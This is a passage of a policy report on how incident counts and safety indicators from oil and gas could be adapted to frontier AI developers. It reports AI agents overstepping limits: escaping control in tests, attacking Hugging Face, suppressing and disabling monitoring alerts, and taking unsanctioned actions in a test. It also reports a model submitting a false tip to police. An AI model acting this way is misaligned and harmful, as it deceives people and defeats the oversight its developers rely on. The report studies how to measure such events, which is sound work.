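If AI developers eventually want to publish results that name each company, their agreement should state the date and make publication automatic unless most members vote against it in public. A company that wanted secrecy would then have to defend it openly. An announced timetable is not enough, because members can let the expectation lapse, as API's did.

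### IOGP's checks and event descriptions

IOGP, the oil and gas producers' association, does not require its members to submit data. According to JPT's *Analysis of Process Safety Data Aims To Keep People Alive*, IOGP began collecting data on process safety events in a 2010 pilot, and a group of process safety engineers and data specialists has reviewed the submissions every year since 2014.

The reviewers read companies' descriptions of Tier 1 events and look for patterns in where material escaped and why. With five years of data, they found that fatal events had different causes from events that harmed the environment, which a bare count would not have shown. They can also correct the tier of an event that a company misclassified, but because they work from submissions, they are unlikely to find events that a company left out.

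IOGP also publishes companies' own accounts of fatal events and events with high potential for harm. AI developers could do the same early on. Six companies may have too few serious events to calculate a useful rate, but engineers can learn from a good description of one event.

*Monthly Reflections July 2026* (Frost, 2026), written by IOGP's safety director, reports that the Tier 1 rate was flat in 2025 and the Tier 2 rate was higher than in 2024. It also reports that the year's worst process safety event was a fire during maintenance that killed four people and permanently impaired four others.

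His figures from a month earlier are hard to reconcile with a flat Tier 1 rate. In *Monthly Reflections June 2026*, Frost (2026) said that the number of Tier 1 events was the same as in 2024 but that members had reported 7 percent fewer hours of work, which would raise the rate by about 8 percent. He may have been rounding, or the process safety rate may use hours from a different set of companies. The drop in hours could mean that members did less work or that fewer of them sent in figures. A voluntary programme should publish the number of companies and their hours beside its rates.

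The June letter contains a clearer warning about injury rates. Members' recordable injury rate fell by 6 percent in 2025, but their fatal accident rate rose by 75 percent, with 52 deaths. A company that looked only at injuries would have thought safety had improved, as BP did at Texas City.

IOGP has made less progress with leading indicators. Its process safety report for 2025, published in July 2026, still counts only Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. *Monthly Reflections May 2026* (Frost, 2026) announced new guidance to help companies develop leading indicators for deaths and permanent injuries, including advice on checking that a safeguard is in place and that it works. By July, IOGP was working with other organizations on leading indicators for process safety. Guidance helps companies choose their own measures, but it doesn't give outsiders figures they can compare.

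IOGP publishes a report on leading indicators for workers' health, so an association can collect such figures from its members. Process safety is probably harder because companies' equipment varies widely. IOGP also plans to ask members for data on incidents that could have killed or permanently injured someone under slightly different circumstances. Companies will have to judge what could have happened, and those judgments are harder to standardize than reports of what did happen.

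### When the worst performers stay outside

A commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster recommended that the US offshore industry regulate itself better, through a body similar to the one the nuclear power industry had created. This recommendation led to the Center for Offshore Safety, whose members accounted for 78 percent of the industry's work hours in US federal waters in 2024.

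Bud's Offshore Energy points out that Cox, the company with by far the most violations in 2024, was not a member of the Center. Neither were several other operators, any of the contractors that run platforms, or major drilling contractors such as Transocean. When neither a drilling contractor nor the operator it works for is a member, the contractor's incidents don't enter the Center's figures.

Deaths are the easiest events to check against other records. From 2020 to 2024, the safety bureau BSEE recorded 12 occupational deaths offshore, and the Center counted three. If deaths had been proportional to hours worked, the Center's members would have had about nine.

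Much of this gap comes from one accident, a helicopter crash on a non-member's platform that killed four of the nine uncounted workers. The 78 percent figure is for 2024, and the share may have been different in earlier years. The blog's criticism still holds, because at least six of the uncounted deaths occurred at non-members' facilities. The blog also reports that the Center missed a death in 2024 during an operation for one of its own members, which is a failure of reporting rather than recruitment.

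The pattern of violations probably continued. In 2025 a few companies again had a disproportionate share, most notably those Bud's Offshore Energy calls the "Cox legacy operators", while the six largest oil producers had excellent records. A voluntary group made up mostly of careful companies can make the industry look safer than it is, even if the figures for its members are accurate.

According to the blog, the Center has also strengthened companies' safety management and spread lessons from incidents. Holmes, the Center's director, claims that its programme for sharing these lessons has measurably improved offshore safety. This may be true, but the Center's count of deaths is too incomplete to be good evidence for it.

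### What AI developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to API or IOGP. In March 2025 its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the three categories it covers:

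- vulnerabilities and other flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them without permission;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

The agreement also limits recipients to nine permitted uses of the information, including detecting threats, improving safety tests and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. These limits are sensible, since a detailed jailbreak is dangerous if misused and a competitor could learn a lot from a description of another company's model.

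According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that have both legitimate and harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. It says the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

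The Forum's account is plausible, because a company that learns of a new jailbreak can test its own models the same day. But neither document gives the number of items members shared or the number of flaws they fixed. Outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contributed or one or two supplied nearly everything.

#### Why this is not a count

The 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a defined threshold, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it. A periodic count would be a fourth activity, which the brief doesn't discuss.

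| Activity | What prompts it | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Someone has something useful to pass on | Other participants |
| Incident reporting | An event meets a defined threshold | A public authority |
| Incident response | An incident is under way | The developer's teams and affected parties |
| Periodic count | The end of a fixed period | The collector |

Suppose a model submits a false form on a real website during a test. The developer could fix the test, warn other developers about the flaw and, if the event were serious enough, notify a regulator. Even if it did all of this well, nobody could calculate a rate or tell whether the other five companies had no such events or just hadn't reported them. A periodic count requires every company to report a number, even if it is zero.

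The brief recommends that lesser incidents and precursor events go mainly through voluntary sharing, because broad reporting rules would overwhelm regulators with minor reports. This is reasonable for regulators, but it makes companies harder to compare, because lesser events are the only ones likely to be frequent enough for comparison and definitions are loosest in voluntary sharing. A periodic count would avoid this conflict, because a company could submit one yearly total of minor events instead of a separate report on each.

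Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that channels for sharing information about AI risks should focus on "signal rather than volume" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). This is sound advice for urgent warnings, but statistics should also include events that teach engineers nothing new, because leaving out familiar events would make a persistent problem seem to disappear.

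### What the Forum would need to collect indicators

The Forum already has members, secure channels and some legal groundwork, but it would need several other things before it could do what API and IOGP do.

The Forum would first need a mandate, because none of the nine permitted uses covers comparing members' safety records or publishing statistics about them. The three categories of information also don't clearly cover events such as Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, since a configuration error in a test is not a flaw in a model. Members would have to sign an additional agreement that required every company to report each year, even if it had no events, and specified what the Forum could publish.

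They would also need common definitions. The brief argues that incident definitions should be specific enough for companies to apply consistently, because vague ones make the data harder to compare. It recommends that companies required to report help write the definitions. The refiners' experience partly supports this, because the people who run plants know where the borderline cases are, but it also shows the danger of giving the reporting companies most of the votes. The Forum could start with a single indicator, such as unauthorized actions on outside systems, and add others once companies had classified a year's events in the same way.

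Checking the data might take only a few staff. API's 2025 survey included 259 events at 92 refineries. If six developers reported a few dozen serious events in total, two or three specialists could read every report. Finding unreported events would be much harder. The staff, or an outside auditor, would need a contractual right to choose and read samples of a developer's logs, which goes well beyond IOGP's review of submissions.

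Wider participation matters more for the Forum than for API because there are few frontier developers. xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not among the Forum's six members. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies, and it could follow API in accepting figures from non-members. A company might agree to submit a yearly return even if it didn't want to join an association run by its rivals. Until the others take part, the Forum should describe its totals as figures for its participants, as IOGP does.

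Independence would be the hardest requirement to meet. Meserole describes the Forum as an industry-supported non-profit with a policy against lobbying. That policy is an advantage, since Bud's Offshore Energy argues that a credible collector should have no ties to an industry advocacy group. But the Forum still depends on support from the industry whose failures it would count. The blog also recommends compulsory participation, independent audits, fees that fund only the reporting system, and publishing company names for the most serious incidents. The Forum could meet some of these conditions by setting up a separate data office with fees fixed for several years. A board that included workers, outside scientists and public officials could approve the methods, much as Norway's Safety Forum does for RNNP.

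### Whether an association is a good choice

The best argument for an association is that it can start quickly. Little more than two years after RP 754 came out, API and AFPM had both received full-year figures for 2011 from most of the refining industry. Meserole argues that in AI, too, building on trusted relationships will be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. The Forum's members were exchanging sensitive information within a year of signing their agreement.

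Associations can also draw on their members' expertise. Engineers who have run a refinery can tell when a description of a leak doesn't make sense, and people who have run model evaluations could judge AI reports in the same way. Companies may be franker with a body that can't fine them, but the Forum warns in its brief that they will limit what they share if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law allows.

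API's voluntary survey covers 94 percent of refining capacity, but that figure measures only participation, and a company that takes part can still leave events out. API's public summary gives no estimate of how many are missing. The figure therefore doesn't show that voluntary collection works better than mandatory reporting, even though SafeOCS misses many valve failures that companies must report by law. An association could look for missing events by commissioning a search of other records, like the one that revealed the valve failures missing from SafeOCS.

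The case against an association is that its members control it. They can shape the definitions, limit the checks and keep their names out of the results. API's history suggests that the greatest danger is a programme that begins well but stops short of anything that would make its members uncomfortable. An industry total puts little pressure on any one refiner, and the five-year average for Tier 1 events has not improved since 2020. Because API chose not to name companies in its results, nobody can say whether doing so would have helped.

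For AI developers, starting with the Forum would probably still be better than waiting for a perfect collector. It could test definitions and produce a first industry total while governments decide what to require. Its members should commit to an outside audit from the start, because API's experience suggests they would find it easy to postpone one later.

The Forum could do very little about a developer that refused to take part. Losing one frontier developer could leave out a large share of all agent hours, whereas a small refinery that stays out of API's survey barely changes the industry's total. Developers with the worst safety results would also have the most reason to refuse.

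## A government body as the collector

Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, a government can force a reluctant developer to take part. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, 2026, and sued the company in November. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which its AI agents had escaped its control during tests, 27 of which it had publicly disclosed.

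These are allegations, and the two figures may use different definitions. If they are comparable, the public knew about only a third of the incidents. The state obtained a figure from only one company, for a single lawsuit, whereas a benchmarking programme needs the same count from every developer every year. No government appears to collect such a count.

### Three kinds of public collector

A regulator can punish a company that doesn't report. It can also produce figures that companies and unions both accept, as Norway's regulator does with RNNP. But a company may word its reports mainly to protect itself, because it knows the regulator can penalize it.

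A statistical agency, such as the one that runs SafeOCS, publishes totals but can't punish anyone. Companies have less to fear from it, but another body has to enforce the duty to report.

A technical institute employs people who can test an AI model themselves and understand what a developer tells them. It usually relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so a developer can decline to hand over its logs.

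In California, AI developers send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Cal OES can't fine a developer for failing to report. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty in court.

### What the laws require

#### California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report every "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

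- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

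A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

These thresholds are so high that a thief could copy a frontier model's weights without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody got hurt. SB 53's whistleblower protections define the same term more broadly, to include thefts of weights that damage property, but that definition doesn't govern what companies report.

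Legislators chose the narrow version late in the process. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The expert report behind the law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), had recommended tracking near misses as well as failures, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. In RP 754's terms, the California law covers a narrower set of incidents than Tier 1 and almost nothing below it.

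The exception is the deception category, which requires no harm. It may cover a case described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI reported in October that agents in use inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened outside a test, but honest companies could easily disagree about whether the category covers it. A developer could argue that the agents had not used deception, or that the episode did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

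A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the law sets no such penalty for them.

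#### California's annual summary

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a published safety indicator. Because the report will be anonymized, readers won't learn which models pose a threat, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out. The law also lets Cal OES decide which figures to include.

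The wording makes trends hard to follow in two ways. First, the summary covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since its last report, whatever year they happened in. If a developer discovers a December 2026 incident in March 2027, and Cal OES finishes its review in early 2028, the incident could first appear in the 2028 summary. Second, Cal OES must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review reports from the public, so a year in which its staff had time for more public reports could look more dangerous.

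Cal OES could solve both problems without a new law if it listed incidents by the year they happened and separated developers' reports from the public's. It should also state how many developers were subject to the law, because readers can learn little from a count of zero unless they know how many companies might have reported.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 aligned some of the act's key definitions with California's. Developers will report critical safety incidents to the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which mainly regulates banks and insurers.

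New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. A developer has 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the agreement reached before the final amendments. Under that agreement, a new office within DFS would also register developers, charge them fees and publish an annual report. The fees could pay for staff to check data, whereas Cal OES has to fund such staff from its general budget.

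A developer may know little about an incident if an unrelated company has modified its model. New York's governor noted this in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and added that the developer may explain it in its report. The problem will grow as more companies release model weights. A counting programme could list such cases separately, because the developer has little control over them.

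Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, as American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

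- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is much lower than California's, since one death or one badly damaged building is enough to meet it. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a detailed way to comply. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Other incidents have deadlines of up to 15 days.

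According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the code also requires a company to send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The company must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. It must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, which partly makes up for weak internal monitoring.

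Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports. Neither the AI Act's article on these models nor the code's commitment on incidents requires the AI Office to publish totals, so the public may learn the least from Europe's reports even if they are the most detailed.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly deaths, injuries or catastrophe; also deception of the developer | Key definitions close to California's | One death, serious harm to health, property or rights, disruption of infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
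| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DFS | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Secrecy | Exempt from the public records law | State law allows agencies to withhold trade secrets | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Published totals | Anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Annual report planned | None required |

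### The Philadelphia tip under each law

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police on a real government website, an unwanted action that could have affected a murder investigation. The incident, which Anthropic itself later found, is a useful test of these definitions.

In California, the first difficulty is that SB 53 may not cover the model. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller, cheaper models, and the company has not published how much computing power it used to train this one. If training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law only encourages Anthropic to report incidents involving the model.

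Even if the law covers the model, the tip is not a critical safety incident. Nobody accessed or altered the model's weights, nobody was hurt or killed, and the possible damage was far below $1 billion. The model deceived the police by giving them false information, but the deception category covers only deception of the developer.

The result might have been different if the police had acted on the tip and injured someone during an arrest. Anthropic would then have had to consider whether it had lost control of the model and whether this had caused the injury. Whether the incident was reportable could thus depend on whether the police department's spam filter let the tip through, even though the model would have done the same thing in both cases. The cost of a refinery fire can likewise depend on chance, such as where someone parked a crane.

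New York's law was not yet in force in July 2026. If its definition follows California's on these points, the tip would not be reportable there either. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", but only when that behavior was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A single false tip is poor evidence of such a risk.

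The European definition is broader, but the tip caused no serious harm to health, property or infrastructure. It might have affected a named person's fundamental rights if it had led police to investigate them, but this is hard to argue because the tip went to spam. The five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches doesn't cover this case, because the model used a public form in the ordinary way.

The tip would still not be reportable if California adopted OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal would extend the law to models in training and evaluation, and to conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but the tip was submitted through a form that anyone can open, which doesn't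 require getting past any controls.

So none of these laws would have required Anthropic to report the tip, though a rule for near misses, like the one California's experts recommended, probably would have.

The laws also differ on much larger events. California alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, and the company said that they accessed five customer datasets. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. OpenAI nevertheless notified the EU's authorities. If California and the EU both published totals for 2026, only the EU's would include the largest known incident of the year.

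### Why incident notices are not indicators

Governments want incident notices so they can respond to emergencies or investigate companies. The notices are a poor measure of safety over time, mainly because the reporting thresholds are high.

Suppose, for illustration, that all frontier developers together have 240 unauthorized model actions a year, and that one in 1,000 is serious enough that the law requires developers to report it. The collector would receive 0.24 notices a year on average, and none in 79 percent of years. If safety then deteriorated and the number of actions doubled, the collector would still receive none in 62 percent of years, so its summary would most likely show no incidents both before and after the change.

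None of these laws requires a zero return, in which a company states that it had no events. A developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents, but it may also have failed to notice them, decided that they fell below the threshold or ignored the law. A signed zero return would at least show that somebody at the company looked, and it would give an investigator a specific statement to check later.

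Notices also have no denominator, because nothing in SB 53 requires developers to report agent hours, test runs or any other measure of activity.

These omissions are reasonable in a law about emergencies. An official deciding whether to warn hospitals doesn't need to know how many agent hours came before the incident. But Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53's purpose is to produce evidence for future policy, and that California will have to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. The notices are too narrow for that purpose, because the law would produce very little evidence in a year when models misbehaved often but never killed anyone.

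### Turning notices into a series

A regular count would fit well into a report that SB 53 already requires. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Legislators could require each summary to include a short statistical return. The example below, from an invented developer, uses the tiers and denominator suggested earlier for unauthorized actions on outside systems.

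| Line of the return | April to June |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 events | 0 |
| Tier 2 events | 7 |
| Agent hours with outside access: testing | 0.2 million |
| Agent hours with outside access: internal use | 0.3 million |
| Agent hours with outside access: customer use | 3.0 million |
| Share of those hours that a monitor reviewed | 60% |
| Events from earlier quarters discovered since the last return | 2 |

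The developer had 7 events in 3.5 million hours, or 2 per million. It can be held to its report of zero Tier 1 events, and the last line lets the collector correct old totals. A company that kept the necessary records could fill in the return in an afternoon. Building those records would take far more work, especially for customer use, where the developer may not know what systems an agent can reach.

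This change would probably require legislation. SB 53 allows Cal OES to adopt regulations that recognize equivalent federal reporting rules, but it doesn't give the agency a general power to demand new data. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but that review doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

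New York may offer an easier route because its new office can make rules. If the RAISE Act allows it, the office could require periodic counts without new legislation. In Europe, the Commission could add regular reporting of these counts to the next version of the code. Its power to request information from developers and enforce the rules began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could request a count from a single company under investigation, but an annual survey would have a stronger basis in the code.

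California is considering broader changes. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) called for more incident reporting, independent testing throughout development and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation. The main recommendations ask for more incident reports but do not mention periodic counts. If the legislature only lowers the reporting threshold, the state will receive more notices but still be unable to calculate a rate.

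Two other California laws signed in 2026 could help with checking developers' returns. One sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A registered auditor could compare a return with the developer's logs, which Cal OES probably lacks the staff to do.

### What the AI institutes can obtain

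The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory standards agency within the Commerce Department. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, also tests models with developers' cooperation.

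Neither institute was set up with legal power to demand a developer's logs or incident counts, and access to a model does not include access to the company's records.

Unlike any legal notice, an institute's own tests provide a denominator. The British institute found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21 percent. Because the number of runs was small, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. Even if another developer's model took such actions in only three of 43 identical runs, the test would need many more runs to show that it was safer, because two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 12 percent of the time.

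More funding can fix a shortage of test data, unlike the shortage of serious incidents at refineries. An institute that wants ten times as much data can run a test ten times as often. It could give every new frontier model the same tasks and internet access, and publish the results side by side. These results would compare models under test conditions, where a model may recognize that it is being tested, and would reveal little about how carefully developers supervise their own agents. A programme would still need the companies' counts for that.

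The institutes could try to obtain those counts by agreement, for example through an annex to an existing testing agreement that commits a developer to send the quarterly return and allow a sample of its logs to be checked. The institute's experts would be well placed to settle borderline cases. But a developer whose figures were getting worse could refuse to renew the annex, and the institute would lose the figures when they were most informative.

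### The US voluntary framework

In June 2026 a presidential executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government access leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until July 1. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

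It is hard to regard CAISI as a purely technical body because the department that houses it can also take a company's best product off the market. A developer that shares an embarrassing test result with CAISI has to consider who else in the department might see it. Norway's regulator has similar powers over oil companies, but it publishes its methods, and workers and employers approve them.

Outsiders can't judge how the American framework works. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There may be good security reasons to keep a particular model's results secret, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold how many models the government has tested, which companies took part and what rules it applied. Early access may reveal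 before release whether a model can do something dangerous, but it doesn't produce a count of what goes wrong during the following year, as a safety indicator would.

### What compulsion gains and costs

The clearest gain from using a government body is coverage, because the state laws and the AI Act apply to developers that meet a threshold, whether or not they belong to an industry association. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, for example, but the AI Act still binds it. A law can also impose one definition on everyone, whereas an association has to negotiate it with the companies that will report.

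The dispute between California and OpenAI suggests that a legal demand can also uncover events that a company would not publish. But it is weak evidence that routine reporting would do the same, because investigators had time to question one company closely. An agency that receives reports from a dozen developers can't do that every quarter. The valve failures missing from SafeOCS are a better guide to what happens when companies must file a form and few people check it.

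Compulsion can also make companies defensive. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, and in November the state filed a suit against the company that centers on the intrusion. A company spokesperson complained to the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The suit is about much more than the disclosure, since it alleges that OpenAI misled the public, but other developers may still conclude that they should describe incidents as narrowly as they can.

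European officials have tried to reduce this fear. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. SB 53 does not bar the use of a report as evidence against the company that filed it. A statistical agency could make a firmer promise because it has no enforcement staff who might want the figures.

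#### Political change

A series of safety figures needs the same definitions for many years, but AI policy has changed every few months. California narrowed its definition before SB 53 passed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and California may rewrite SB 53 in 2027. According to the American Enterprise Institute's report, mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument for making safety rules flexible, but it applies less to counting rules. If a definition has to change, the collector should publish figures under both the old and new versions for at least a year.

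The federal government may also override the states. The National Law Review notes that President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the danger to these laws comes from Congress and the courts. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

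California's figures could shrink even without a court ruling. SB 53 lets Cal OES recognize a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, and developers that follow that standard could comply with state law without sending their reports to California. New York's office will also be able to approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk. This spares companies from filing twice, but incidents could be missing from the state's annual summary only because they were reported elsewhere. Before approving a federal standard, Cal OES should ask the federal agency to agree to send it yearly totals. The voluntary framework would not be a suitable substitute because, as Lawfare describes it, it provides access to models before release, not incident reports.

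### National borders and a joint programme

The Philadelphia tip involved a San Francisco company and a police department in Pennsylvania. In the British institute's test, a government body ran a model made in another country and affected people and organizations outside both countries. Any one government will see only part of this activity, and national totals can't simply be added together.

Suppose that in a future year California reports 5 incidents, New York 4 and the EU 3. The true total could be anywhere from 5, if every incident on the shorter lists is also on California's, to 12, if the lists don't overlap. Readers can't work out the total from anonymized summaries. The collectors could solve this by giving each incident a single reference number that they all use, starting when the developer first reports it, and by publishing one combined total without duplicates.

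Governments would also need a common definition, at least for statistics. Each could keep its own threshold for emergency notices while using the same tiers as the others for the periodic count. API and IOGP already do something similar, since a refinery can have legal duties to several authorities and still classify a leak once under RP 754.

The AI institutes could draft such a definition through their existing network. Its founding members in November 2024 included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, and members have since tested models together. Singapore's proposed pilot on international incident reporting could provide a first trial. China was not a founding member, so the largest group of developers outside the United States would probably be missing at first.

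Confidentiality rules could make it harder for governments to share incident reports with each other. SB 53 allows officials to pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments. The institutes could avoid much of this problem by exchanging counts instead of reports. Each government would require a return from the developers based in its territory, check it, and send the tier totals and agent hours to a small joint office.

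The joint office would work best as a statistical body with no power to punish. National regulators would enforce the duty to file, and the institutes would rule on borderline cases. Dividing the work this way would cost more than giving it all to one agency, and the arrangement could break down if a large country withdrew. The United States would have the most influence, because most of the companies are there. Without American filings, a joint programme could still publish the institutes' side-by-side tests of any models they can use, but it would have very few counts from companies to pool.

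## Keeping company figures confidential when there are few companies

A developer will want to know who will see its event counts before it hands them over. Britain publishes each company's offshore oil and gas releases by name. Norway has published some company results under codes instead of names. SafeOCS, the US offshore programme, keeps the contents of companies' reports even from the regulator that pays for it. Confidentiality is harder to offer AI developers because there are so few, and when only six companies contribute to a total, each can work out a good deal about the other five.

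### Names, codes and totals

The *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2025) from OEUK, the British offshore industry's trade association, lists the 35 releases that 21 companies reported to the safety regulator HSE between January and June 2025. Each entry gives the date, company, installation, material, quantity and severity, so anyone can see that Shell's Nelson platform lost 1,363 kg of oil on February 2. Companies must report these releases by law, so they can't avoid the publicity by declining to take part.

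The list comes out about six weeks after each quarter, before anyone has validated the data. The largest release, 6,890 kg of gas at CNOOC's Golden Eagle platform in May, still had no severity rating by late August. CNOOC had four releases, more than any other company, but the list doesn't include hours worked or production, so readers can't tell from it whether CNOOC's rate was high.

HSE publishes its detailed historical records only in "non-attributable" form, according to its *Hydrocarbon releases system*. It is reasonable to publish basic facts with company names and details without them. But if a named list and an anonymous dataset cover the same period, a date and an exact quantity could be enough to match their entries.

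Norway's regulator has reported companies' leak rates under codes instead of names. Vinnem explains that each company knows its own code and can see where it stands, but the public can't tell which companies need to improve. He would like to see results for each large and medium-sized operator on a much broader indicator. It would include equipment tests and worker surveys, which would give it enough data.

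With only six AI developers, readers could easily work out which company each code stands for. For example, if the coded results are 12, 5, 1, 1, 1 and 0 events, and one developer has publicly announced seven such events that year, it must be the one with 12. Keeping the same codes every year would let readers who identify a company once follow it from then on, but changing them would prevent anyone outside from following any company's trend.

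In the United States, the safety bureau BSEE posts spreadsheets of offshore incidents that name the operator and facility, according to the National Academies, while SafeOCS publishes only totals for equipment failures and near misses.

| | What the regulator sees | What other companies and the public see |
|---|---|---|
| UK release list | The full report | Company, installation, quantity and severity |
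| Norwegian leak rates | Company figures | Company figures under a code |
| SafeOCS, mandatory reports | Date, company and reference number | Industry totals |
| SafeOCS, voluntary reports | Industry totals | Industry totals |

### How SafeOCS protects a report

In 2013, BSEE and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics agreed to set up SafeOCS. According to *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data* (Collia and Moreau, 2019), BSEE first wanted individual workers to report near misses, but companies preferred to verify the details and submit the reports themselves. Collia and Moreau both worked on the programme for the statistics bureau. Reporting through companies probably improved the quality of the reports, but it also gave employers control over their contents.

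A 2002 law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), protects both the mandatory and the voluntary reports. SafeOCS's *General FAQs* list its main effects:

- No government agency, including BSEE, can demand a copy of a company's report.
- Courts can't subpoena a report or admit it as evidence.
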